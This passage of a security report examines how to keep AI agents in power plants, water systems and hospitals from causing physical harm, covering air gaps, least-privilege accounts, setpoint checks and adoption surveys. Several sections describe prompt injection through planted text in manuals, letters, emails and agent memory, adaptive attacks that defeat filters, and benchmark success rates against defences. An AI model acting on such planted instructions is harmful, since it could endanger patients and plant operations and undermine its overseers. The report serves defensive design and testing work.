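Xu Zou of Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, blames "the persistent assumption of isolation". The count can't show how many owners believed their equipment was isolated. Still, a hospital that thinks its ventilation controls have no outside connection should have someone trace the cables, search for modems and try to reach the internet from inside.

### AI inside the gap and Vaughan's two rules

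An air gap keeps out AI that runs on outside servers, but not a model that the owner installs on a computer behind it. In ExecutiveBiz's *Cloudera's Rob Gilman on Private AI, Airgapped Environments*, Gilman, whose company sells data and AI software, says that intelligence teams already run language models on classified data in air-gapped networks. Vaughan notes that vendors now offer AI agents for "fully disconnected" operation in critical infrastructure.

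Unlike a cloud service, a model inside the air gap has no vendor connection for an attacker to hijack, and the vendor can't replace it overnight. But it can go wrong in the same ways as any other model, and a contractor's USB drive can still bring in a manual with a hidden instruction. If the model has write access to the control system, the gap doesn't protect against its mistakes.

Vaughan therefore proposes two rules for critical systems.

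1. Nothing comes in from outside. The systems get their own networks on dedicated lines, and where data has to leave, it goes through a data diode.
2. Nobody deploys AI inside. A model may read exported data, but it may not serve as a controller, an operator or an agent with access to valves.

Dolejš would apply the rules only where a hostile takeover could endanger many lives. His list covers control of the power grid, water and wastewater, national payment settlement, air traffic control, emergency dispatch centres and the command of weapons. It does not include hospitals. The machines on the list would keep running without their link to the public internet, and everything else would stay connected.

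Taken literally, the second rule would also remove the small predictive models that some controllers use to balance loads or detect a faulty sensor. Prompt injection doesn't work on those models, and one that only raises an alarm can't move a valve. A narrower rule against all language models and any other learned model with write access would avoid most of the danger and keep these benefits.

Vaughan answers the objection about cost by noting that energy companies own so much unused optical fibre along their lines that they rent it out. He adds that the Federal Reserve and the payments network SWIFT still use private lines. His argument is convincing for a national grid operator, but much less so for a small town whose pumping stations use mobile modems because nobody laid a cable to them.

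For such a town, cutting the public link without replacing it could leave the control centre unable to monitor or control its stations. The local controllers would keep running, but staff would have to drive out to make any change. In another SANS survey from 2026, only 15 percent of 696 practitioners said that their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 40 percent didn't know. By contrast, all the security chiefs who answered a separate survey expected their plants to keep running through a full compromise of their IT, and 38 percent expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). The practitioners' answers deserve more weight, since they would have to run the plant.

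The need for remote maintenance is probably the hardest objection to an air gap, and it isn't among the four that Vaughan answers. Plants depend heavily on their vendors. In the same survey, 58 percent of respondents said they would be down within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 10 percent said they could operate indefinitely. A vendor can send an engineer instead of logging in, but then a compressor that fails at two in the morning may not be repaired until noon.

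One compromise is a cable with a physical switch, which staff turn on for a supervised session and off afterwards. If sessions total two hours a month, the link is connected about 0.3 percent of the time. An intruder who already controls the vendor's computer can wait for a session, so someone at the plant still has to watch what the vendor does. This is no longer a true air gap, but it is much safer than a link that stays connected all year.

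Vaughan concedes that disconnection is inconvenient and uses the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack to decide which systems need it. The attack hit the American company's billing system, not its pipeline controls, yet fuel deliveries stopped. He concludes that companies should isolate the equipment that can do physical harm, not every computer they own. The same case shows that protecting this equipment through isolation doesn't guarantee that service will continue.

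### Sending data out and bringing advice back

Complete disconnection also cuts off useful information. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* warns that owners who isolate a system without a way to monitor it may miss an intruder, and that operators rely on its data to run the plant. OPSWAT sells data diodes, but the problem is real. CISA and its partners also encourage owners to push data out so that an AI needs no standing access to the control network.

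In a hospital with this arrangement, the building management system copies its readings to a server at the edge of the control network, and a data diode passes them to a second server outside. An AI model analyses that copy and might report that a chilled-water pump is wearing out. An engineer reads the report, checks the pump and enters any change at the control system herself.

The time between a problem and a response is the sum of three delays:

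response time = export interval + analysis time + time for a person to act

If the readings leave every five minutes, the analysis takes one minute, and the engineer needs half an hour, the response can take up to 36 minutes. That would be fast enough for the overfilling water tank if the engineer can close the valve from her desk, but far too slow for the isolation room.

| AI use | Does it survive one-way export? |
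|---|---|
| Predicting pump failures | Yes, because repairs can wait for days |
| Summarising alarm logs | Yes |
| Recommending a weekly setpoint | Yes, if an engineer enters it |
| Answering questions about a live fault | Partly, because the model sees only data that has already left |
| Adjusting airflow every minute | No |
| Closing a valve when a pipe bursts | No |

Owners lose less than the last two rows might suggest, because a conventional controller can regulate airflow and a pressure switch can close a valve without any AI. They mainly lose the savings from continuous optimisation, such as when a model adjusts many chillers at once as the weather changes. An owner would have to weigh those savings against the damage a bad command could do.

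If data can only flow out of the plant, the outside model's recommendations get back in through the engineer who enters them. If she copies every recommendation without checking it, someone who hijacks the model can operate the plant through her, though more slowly. The controller should therefore reject values outside safe limits no matter who enters them.

### Why a health record can't be disconnected

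A hospital can separate its ventilation, medical gas and generators because they don't need outside data to run, but the electronic health record does need it. When a doctor orders a blood test, the order may go to an outside laboratory, which has to send back the result. A prescription goes to a pharmacy in town, which may reply with a question about the dose. Insurers receive claims and return approvals, and another hospital may need the chart when the patient moves.

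This traffic flows both ways, so a single data diode can't carry it. A second diode pointing inwards would let the replies in, but a reply can contain injected text. Staff could exchange everything on paper, as the hospitals in Brockton and Boston did for a time during their outages, but a hospital that air-gapped its record would have to work that way permanently.

Hospitals can isolate a copy of their patient records, though. *The National Cyber Strategy*, marketing material from the diode manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense, describes protected vaults for clinical records. A vault wouldn't stop ransomware from locking the live records, but the hospital could restore them from the copy, except for entries made since the last update.

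Medical devices vary in how much they depend on a network. A ventilator or an infusion pump can run at the bedside without one, but many pumps receive their dose limits over the hospital network. If a hospital disconnected 1,000 pumps and a technician needed ten minutes to update each by hand, each round of updates would take about 167 hours of work. Disconnecting a bedside monitor could be dangerous if nurses rely on it to send alarms to their station. For such devices, a separate network segment that allows only the necessary messages is usually more practical than an air gap.

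An AI tool that drafts orders or files test results has to work inside the live patient record and share its network connections. Because the hospital can't remove those connections, it has to limit what the tool's account can read and change.

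## Can least privilege make an agent safe enough to connect?

An agent that works in a live patient record will eventually read text written to mislead it, and no developer can promise that the model will ignore that text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a programming agent, in which attackers succeeded in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred.

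Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task needs. People argue for it on the assumption that some attack will succeed. If an owner can't prevent the agent from being fooled, he can still limit what a fooled agent can do.

expected harm ≤ chance that the agent goes wrong × worst harm that its permissions allow

Least privilege limits the harm an agent can do, whether an attacker hijacks it or the model makes a mistake. An owner can work out the worst case beforehand by reading the list of permissions. Training and filters reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, but that chance is hard to estimate because attackers keep changing their methods.

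Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them because it received the programmer's query and the visitor's text as one string. Programmers solved this by fixing the query's structure before adding the visitor's text, so the database could treat that text only as data. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates an instruction from a quotation. Narisetty and colleagues therefore conclude that the separation has to happen outside the model, at the point where an action takes effect.

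### The layers, from identity to safety system

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to help its engineers run the ventilation. The agent will read alarm logs, look for worn filters and suggest setpoints.

An agent first needs its own account. If it borrows an engineer's login, it can do everything she can, and the log won't show which of them gave a command. With a separate account, staff can shut the agent out without locking out anyone else. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97 percent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Many owners evidently neglect these controls, but without a comparable figure for organisations that had no breach, the study can't show how many breaches the controls would have prevented.

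The agent's account should be read-only by default. The account's permissions have to enforce this, because an instruction such as "never change anything" is just text, and a planted instruction can contradict it.

If the agent has to write to the control system, it should get narrow tools instead of general access. A general tool might let it send any value to any controller, while a narrow one accepts only a ward from a fixed list and a temperature between 19 and 23 °C. An attacker who completely controls the agent can then make some wards uncomfortable but can't change the medical gas supply.

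Permissions can also expire. If the agent adjusts setpoints in two 15-minute sessions a day, a permission that lasts only for those sessions is valid about 2 percent of the time. Someone who steals it between sessions can't use it, though someone who hijacks the agent during a session can.

Every command should pass through a separate program that applies fixed rules. Security engineers call this a reference monitor, and since the 1970s they have required that it check every command, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. Some designs instead use a second language model to judge the agent's actions, but *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) warns that prompt injection can manipulate that model too.

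Michael Hoffman of SANS recommends checking an AI's setpoints against equipment specifications, as control systems already do with what operators enter. According to Help Net Security, he wants four checks between the AI and the controller:

1. Reject any value outside the equipment's limits.
2. Cap how fast a value can change.
3. Flag anything outside the normal operating range.
4. Require a person to sign off on safety-related changes.

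The rate cap is there because a plant can shut down when a setting changes too suddenly, even if the new value is acceptable. The flag catches values that the equipment can tolerate but that nobody has an obvious reason to choose, such as full cooling in January.

A testbed for small networked devices shows how this division of labour can work with language models. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proposed security measures from a catalogue of ten, while a conventional program alone decided which to activate. The program never activated conflicting measures or exceeded the available resources in workloads of 500 and 1,000 decisions with replayed attack traffic. Its fixed rules guaranteed this, but they could not guarantee that the agents had proposed the best response to an attack.

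When a change needs human approval, the engineer should apply it under her own login, so that the agent has no permission that would let it approve its own request. Mike Carr of Xona Systems told Food Engineering that owners should isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment and have a person approve any change the tools recommend for critical infrastructure.

Finally, a safety system should work even if all the other layers fail. In an isolation room, this system is the pressure switch that restores the fan speed. It needs its own sensor and wiring, and a limit that neither the agent nor the software that checks the agent's commands can change.

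### Two safe values that make an unsafe room

A separate limit on each value isn't enough when safety depends on two values together. In an illustrative case, an isolation room receives 600 cubic metres of supply air an hour and the exhaust fan removes 750, with the other 150 seeping in from the corridor. The engineers require exhaust to exceed supply by at least 100.

They let an AI adjust both flows and set a separate limit on each:

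Supply: 550 to 700

Exhaust: 650 to 800

The AI chooses 700 for supply and 650 for exhaust. Each value is within its limit, so the software accepts both. But the difference is now

650 − 700 = −50

The room receives 50 cubic metres of air an hour more than the fan removes, and the surplus carries the patient's germs into the corridor. A check that the fan removes at least 100 cubic metres an hour more than the room receives would have blocked the command.

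Half of the combinations that the two limits permit break the engineers' rule, and about one in 18 reverses the airflow. The engineers could narrow the supply limits to 550 to 600 and the exhaust limits to 700 to 800, which would always leave a difference of at least 100. But this would also forbid more than half of the safe combinations and lose much of the energy saving that the AI was installed to provide.

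A rate cap wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the AI may change each flow by at most 20 cubic metres an hour every five minutes. If it raises the supply and lowers the exhaust each time, the difference shrinks by 40 per step. It falls below 100 at the second step and reverses at the fourth, 15 minutes after the first. That delay helps only if an alarm alerts an engineer.

The order of commands also matters. Supply of 680 and exhaust of 790 is a safe pair, but if the supply rises first, the difference drops to 70 until the exhaust catches up. The software therefore has to check the state of the room after each command and raise the exhaust first. Because it checks only the values the AI requests, it won't detect that a slipping belt has slowed the exhaust fan, but the pressure switch would.

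Real plants have many such combinations. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that controlled the chillers at two commercial sites. It had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting readings. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it very difficult to list all the rules in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other values. Sometimes the limits together left the AI no permitted command, and the researchers had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary.

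In the electronic health record (EHR), a comparable design would let an agent draft a drug order but not sign it. The agent's permission would cover one patient and expire when the doctor closed the chart. An instruction planted in a referral letter could still make the agent draft a wrong order for that patient, but the agent couldn't open any other patient's chart.

Separate limits on drugs and doses are inadequate here too. An order for an approved drug at a normal adult dose can still be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys, so the software has to check the drug, the dose and the patient's condition together. An agent limited to one patient can't find everyone who takes a recalled drug, but a separate tool that can search many charts without changing them could.

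### Google's cooling control

The best-known example of an AI that gradually gained write access to building equipment is the one that cools Google's data centres. At first it only recommended settings to the staff, and Evans and Gao (2016) announced the results in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. Google (2016) describes switching the recommendations on and off at a working data centre and using 40 percent less energy for cooling when they were on. Additional models predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation wouldn't push the data centre past its operating limits.

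Two years later Google let the AI control the cooling directly. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that it was managing several data centres by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators had asked for the change because carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

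The system worked in a five-minute cycle.

1. A cloud-based AI received readings from thousands of sensors.
2. It predicted how much energy different combinations of commands would use.
3. It discarded commands that broke the operators' limits or whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence.
4. It sent the best remaining command to the data centre.
5. The local control system checked the command against its own limits and then carried it out.

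Operators could take over at any time. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, and conventional rules were available as a backup. The local check is especially valuable for security, because even someone who hijacked the cloud service couldn't make the data centre accept a command outside its own limits.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months. Google had kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. Google calculated the 30 percent figure differently from the earlier 40 percent figure, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the narrower range reduced savings.

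Luo and colleagues, who worked at Google, DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane, then tested a similar system at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's conventional system. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

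The AI kept within most of the limits on temperatures and other readings about as often as the conventional controls did, though neither always did. It could guarantee that its commands stayed within limits, but keeping the readings within theirs depended on how accurately it predicted them. Trane's building management system also checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

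Progress since then is harder to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane work as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other sites can achieve. Development continues, however. The controller in *From Data to Valves* (2026) adjusts the chilled-water valves of buildings in hot climates. It learns within a built-in safety envelope on a device in the building, so its control decisions don't depend on a cloud service.

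These systems provide fairly good evidence that fixed limits can contain a predictive model's mistakes for months at a time, although most of that evidence comes from the companies that built the systems. An agent that reads letters and tickets can also be deceived by their contents, so it needs a different kind of test.

### Designs that confine an agent

Researchers test such agents in simulated banks, offices and travel agencies. The agent gets an ordinary task, and some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instruction. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out that instruction. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks it completes.

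Many defences have scored well only because the attacks used to test them never changed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using a second model to revise each planted instruction over six rounds based only on whether earlier versions had worked. The table gives results against these adaptive attacks for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and rather old model. The last column gives losses on tasks without any attack.

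| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.4% | |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injected instruction | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filters out text that looks like an injected instruction | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| Progent | Checks each use of a tool against rules based on the user's request | 7.7% | Up to 7 percentage points |
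| DRIFT | Restricts tools to a plan based on the user's request, and has a model look for conflicting instructions | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |

PIGuard blocked all of the fixed attacks, so a buyer who saw only that result would have thought it was perfect. But filters like PIGuard have to recognise malicious text, and an attacker can keep rewording it. Progent's task is easier because it doesn't have to recognise the attack. If the user asked for a summary, Progent gives the agent no permission to send money, however persuasive the planted text is.

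The wording of the task also strongly affects how often attacks succeed. When users left the choice of action to a document, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, fixed attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the two more precise kinds of request. A hospital that tells an agent to "do whatever this referral letter asks" is making the riskiest kind of request. With Progent, DRIFT or a design called ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace it back to the user, the success rate was no higher than 11 percent for any kind of request.

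Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately, on a small open-weight model. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack they designed to get around it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, though they acknowledge that the attack may have been weak. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and required about 15 times as many calls to the model. The study is small and hasn't been peer reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind.

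That 18-point loss is much larger than the seven-point loss Ma and colleagues found. The two studies measured different things, since Ma and colleagues counted tasks without an attack. The model probably matters too. Progent uses a language model to write its rules, and Narisetty and colleagues used the same small model that ran the agent. A weak model may well write rules that block legitimate work.

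Results for CaMeL, one of the strictest designs, vary even more. It tracks where each piece of data came from and prevents untrusted data from triggering an important action. Narisetty and colleagues report that its developers found one model completed 77 percent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it, and that no attack within their threat model succeeded. *AgentSys* (2026) also found no successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a less capable model, but CaMeL reduced the agent's usefulness by more than half. Ma and colleagues rated CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of their five models.

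*AgentSys* introduces a rival design that let 0.78 percent of attacks succeed and scored 64.36 percent for usefulness, slightly higher than with no defence. Its developers produced these figures themselves, and it wasn't among the ten defences that Ma and colleagues attacked adaptively.

None of these simulations included a hospital or a control system, and newer models may resist injection better. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 percent of the time, even without a defence. The ranking is still useful, because the designs that restrict actions mostly withstood adaptation better than the filters did. An attack success rate of 7.7 percent would be far too high for an agent that can open a valve unsupervised, but it could be tolerable for one that can only give drafts to a doctor, provided the doctor reads them.

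### When the permitted action is the wrong one

Even perfectly enforced permissions don't ensure that a permitted action makes sense. Suppose the ventilation agent may postpone a filter change by a week. Each delay is harmless, but an agent that postpones every filter change in the hospital every week will eventually leave the wards without enough air. The owner also needs a limit on the total, such as five postponements a month. Narisetty and colleagues say the next thing to test is an attack that uses only authorised actions.

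Some useful tasks also require the agent to act on outside text. The Epic tool that books a follow-up after a worrying X-ray has to act on the radiologist's report. If the hospital prevents outside text from triggering any action, the tool can't do its job. Tracing where text came from can fail too, for example when a clerk pastes a referral letter into her own request and the software treats all of it as her instruction.

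Several agents with narrow permissions can add up to one with broad access. Suppose one agent reads contractors' emails and writes maintenance tickets, a second turns tickets into proposed setpoints, and a third applies proposals that fall within the limits. Together they could let a stranger's email move a damper, even though no single agent can both read email and control the damper. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how authorised actions can combine to cause harm and how one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions to others that trust it. Chu also warns that a malicious document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Permissions that expire after each session don't prevent this unless the memory is cleared too. Owners should therefore review the permissions of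 all connected agents as if they belonged to a single account.

Human approval is weaker than it looks if people approve by habit. If an agent proposes a change every two minutes during an eight-hour shift, and an engineer needs three minutes to check each one properly, checking them all would take 12 hours.

240 proposals × 3 minutes = 12 hours

She can't do 12 hours of checking in an eight-hour shift, so she will approve most of the proposals without checking them properly. Narisetty and colleagues mention this kind of fatigue but don't measure it. The complaint from Google's operators is evidence that reviewing an AI's advice can become a burden, though Google responded by removing the review and adding automatic limits.

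If fixed rules handle the routine changes and send the engineer only one in 40, she has six to check, which takes 18 minutes. This works only if the rules pick out the right six. The hospital can test her checking by occasionally including a bad proposal that the software will block even if she approves it. If she approves eight of every ten, the approval step provides little protection.

Restricting actions also doesn't stop a poisoned document from leading a read-only agent to give an engineer false advice. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from their design's goals. Read access can also help an attacker. PLCBench's agents were better at causing harmful conditions when they had more data about the process. An agent that predicts when filters will clog needs the pressure on each side of the filter and the date it was last changed, but not the network diagram, the alarm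 settings or the floor plan of the isolation ward.

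## How isolated are these AI deployments in practice?

Some owners already let AI send commands to their control systems, and about as many don't know whether they do. In the 2026 SANS survey on AI threats to control systems, 37 percent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. According to Help Net Security, 26 percent of the operational deployments could write data or commands back to the control system, most of them through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26 percent. Owners could therefore rule out write access for at most 48 percent of operational deployments.

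A rough calculation turns this into a share of all organisations:

AI can write: 0.37 × 0.26 ≈ 10 percent

AI can write, or might be able to: 0.37 × 0.52 ≈ 19 percent

The real shares may be lower, because the 37 percent includes pilots and the 26 percent may not. "Data or commands" is also a broad category, covering both an AI that writes a forecast of tomorrow's demand into a plant's database and one that closes a valve.

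Michael Hoffman of SANS wrote the report. The announcement of its launch, SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), lists him as a speaker alongside OPSWAT's director of product marketing and thanks an unnamed sponsor. The sponsor is probably OPSWAT, which paid for SANS's 2025 survey of control system security, according to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*. Neither the announcement nor Help Net Security's article gives the number of respondents, their sectors or the exact questions. If 100 people answered the question about write access, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 26 percent figure would be about 17 to 35 percent. With 400 people, it would be about 22 to 30 percent. Even these ranges assume a random sample.

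### Other surveys of adoption

Surveys of AI in industry give very different totals, mostly because they count different things. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), 20 percent of respondents described their deployment as mature, 41 percent as broad and 25 percent as early, while 14 percent were exploring or piloting. These answers add up to 100 percent, so organisations with no interest in AI either weren't in the sample or had no suitable answer to choose. RCR Wireless (2026) reports that the survey covered more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries and 21 industrial sectors.

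Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at large infrastructure operators. Only 19 percent used AI in four or more operational areas, such as process optimisation and predictive maintenance, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). A fourth survey, by Takepoint Research, asked about AI that protects control systems. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 5.0 percent of respondents had AI agents doing this work in production and 16.2 percent were testing them.

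| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | AI in live operations, mature or across several sites | 61% |
| SANS | AI for automation, optimisation or process control, including pilots | 37% |
| Palo Alto Networks | AI in four or more operational areas | 19% |
| Takepoint | AI agents for OT security, in production | 5.0% |

AI can be widely adopted without being able to operate equipment. In Takepoint's survey, the most common security uses were threat detection (33.8 percent) and network monitoring (31.5 percent), which can usually work from a copy of the traffic. Incident response (22.2 percent) is riskier because a tool that blocks suspicious traffic can also block a legitimate command.

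AI seems to be moving closer to the equipment. Robert M. Lee writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that owners are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. He doesn't say how many owners are doing this, and his company, Dragos, sells monitoring for control systems. In Cisco's survey, 97 percent of leaders expected AI to significantly increase their need for network connections. Cisco sells network equipment, but the expectation is plausible and conflicts with any plan to isolate these systems.

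Staff shortages are another reason for adoption. A third of the organisations in SANS's main 2026 survey (separate from the one on AI threats) were deploying AI or automation to make up for a lack of staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). A plant that installs AI because it is short of engineers may also have too few to check what the AI's account can do.

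### Why owners may not know whether their AI can write

An owner may not know whether an AI system can operate the plant. According to SANS, this is because such a system typically combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the controls.

An AI service bought as an advisory tool can end up controlling equipment, even when all the documents describing the system are accurate. Suppose a hospital buys a service to save energy on its chillers, and the purchase order describes it as advisory. According to the AI company's manual, the model sends "recommendations" to an interface. The cloud host's contract covers the secure delivery of messages between two accounts. According to the chiller vendor's manual, the interface accepts readings and setpoints from any account with the operator role.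 A technician gave the AI service that role during installation because the narrower one didn't show all the readings. As a result, a recommendation that arrives in the right format will change the chilled-water temperature.

Responsibility is often divided within the owner's organisation as well. The IT department may manage the cloud account while the plant's engineers manage the controllers. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 74 percent of respondents had not integrated the security operations of IT and plant engineering. In SANS's main survey, only 20 percent had a fully functional programme for managing risks from outside suppliers.

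Takepoint found that only 11.9 percent of owners had formally mapped and reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or the continuity of operations. The survey's sponsors sell security products and benefit from a low number. But the result fits with SANS's finding that a quarter of respondents were unsure, and few owners would have reason to understate their diligence.

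The most reliable way to find out whether an AI has write access to a controller is to test it. During a planned shutdown, an engineer can sign in with the AI's account, send a small change to a setpoint that affects nothing, and see whether the controller accepts it. If it does, the AI has write access, regardless of how the contract is worded. The owner should then find out whether anything between the AI and the controller checks the values, as Hoffman recommends.

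### The networks around the AI

An AI with read-only access is still on a network that other people may be able to enter. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 44 percent of respondents named devices reachable from the internet as a way in for attackers, up from 33 percent in 2025. This was the largest increase for any entry point, ahead of removable media. The 44 percent is the share of respondents who named such devices, not the share of plants that have them.

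Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted about 134,000 exposed hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, up only 4 percent from about 129,000 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). Owners therefore probably didn't connect a third more equipment in one year. More likely, attackers now find exposed devices faster, or owners notice more of the attempts. In the SANS survey, 39 percent of respondents had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices.

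About 70 percent of the hosts that Censys found were on consumer and mobile networks, often behind cellular modems at remote sites. Verizon's mobile network alone carried 27.5 percent of the exposed operator screens. Registration records for those addresses list the phone company rather than the water utility, so a researcher who finds an open pump control may not know whom to contact. More than 80 percent of the hosts also ran an ordinary IT service, such as a web page or remote login, which an intruder could attack without knowing any industrial protocol.

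Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory counted 1.77 million internet addresses for 2024, according to Help Net Security, about 13 times Censys's number of hosts. The two counts can't be compared directly because their definitions and methods differ. Their trends also differ, as the number of addresses in the larger count grew by 41.6 percent in a year. The number of distinct devices and services identified at those addresses grew by 332 percent, which suggests that part of the growth came from better identification.

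Tridium Niagara, a product line that often connects to heating, ventilation and air conditioning, ranked first among manufacturers in the larger count. Hospitals use equipment like this, but the count doesn't separate them from offices and hotels. It also doesn't show how many medical devices are exposed, because a search for industrial and building equipment may miss devices such as patient monitors.

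Kaspersky, a Russian security company, measures how often threats reach computers inside the network. In the third quarter of 2026, its software blocked malicious objects on 23.36 percent of the building automation computers it protects, compared with 19.17 percent of all control system computers, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского»: количество промышленных киберугроз в мире выросло сразу в шести секторах* (2026). Most of these threats came from the internet, and other sources included email, removable drives and shared folders. Evgeny Goncharov, who leads Kaspersky's industrial security team, says the figure should ideally be zero, because every blocked object had already passed the outer defences.

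These Kaspersky figures are fairly direct evidence that many computers used for building control have some connection to the internet, since a computer behind a true air gap can't be exposed to threats from it. However, a blocked object doesn't mean that anyone broke in, and Kaspersky's customers aren't a random sample of buildings.

### Inspections of water systems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has inspection data, which the surveys lack. In May 2024, it reported that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic federal cybersecurity requirements. According to Hammer, the EPA's examples included unchanged default passwords, a single login shared by all staff, and former employees who could still sign in.

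The agency may have chosen to inspect systems it expected to be weak, and the figure is more than two years old. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most small and without an IT department, so there is little reason to think they have all fixed these problems since.

Each of the EPA's examples would make an AI connection more dangerous. At a plant with one shared login, a contractor who installs an AI assistant will probably give it that login. If the plant later cancelled the service, it would have to change the password for the entire staff to shut the assistant out, and a plant that never removed former employees' access might not do that.

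Larger operators have related problems. In SANS's main survey, the theft or misuse of logins shared between IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most frequently cited type of incident, at 31 percent. An attacker with such a login can get through the firewall between the office and the plant as an authorised user.

### AI software and its logins

Exposed AI software is growing much faster than exposed control equipment. Censys found 164,088 internet addresses running such software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a 63 percent increase in nine months. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April.

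The most common product in the count was n8n, with 113,926 hosts. It automates tasks by linking services together, and people now use it to connect AI agents to other software. Of the n8n servers that reported their version, 76.1 percent ran a release with at least one known flaw rated 9.0 or higher on the usual ten-point severity scale. n8n servers also store the logins for every service they connect.

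Hobbyists and small businesses may run many of these servers, and the count doesn't link any of them to a plant or hospital. The danger arises when a facilities team uses the same tool to pass alarms from the building management system to a language model. Anyone who broke into that server could take the building system's login from it without having to fool the model.

In IBM's 2025 figures, 13 percent of organisations reported a breach involving AI, and 97 percent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97 percent figure therefore does not describe organisations in general.

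0.13 × 0.97 ≈ 12.6 percent of all organisations

The study therefore doesn't show that 97 percent of organisations lack such controls. According to Food Engineering, the most common incidents came through compromised applications, plug-ins or the interfaces between programs, and they happened in business systems, not in plants. This is still a useful warning for the hospital with the chiller service, because its AI would include software from several suppliers.

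Controls designed for AI are uncommon in plants too, and owners seldom test them. Just over a third of Takepoint's respondents had controls to protect their AI tools from manipulation or tampering in the supply chain. Only 7.6 percent were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

Scott Reynolds, a former president of the International Society of Automation, told *Food Engineering* that owners who segment their networks should have little risk from embedded AI, because the network will block any AI communication outside its zone. He is right about AI that the owner never meant to connect. But most of the AI with write access in the SANS survey worked through the cloud, so those owners must already have allowed its traffic through.

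### Hospitals

None of these figures shows what hospitals let their AI agents read or change. Vendors' product descriptions show some of this. Epic's X-ray tool, for example, must be able to write to the patient's record and the appointment calendar. But a list of features doesn't show whether the tool signs in under its own account, whether that account could also alter a medication list, or whether the log separates the tool's entries from those of the clinician using it.

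A hospital can find out for itself with a test copy of the record and some invented patients.

1. Staff let the agent finish an ordinary task, then check whose name the log gives for each change.
2. A tester signs in with the agent's account and tries to open a chart, and change an entry, that the task doesn't require.
3. An administrator disables the account. The agent should stop, and everyone else should be able to keep working.

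If the log in the first test shows a nurse's name, a mistake like the 9,600 wrong medication lists in the earlier example would take much longer to repair. The second test matters more for ransomware, and the tester should also try shared drives, email and administrators' tools. A hospital would have to repeat all three tests after major updates, because a vendor may widen the account's access to support a new feature.

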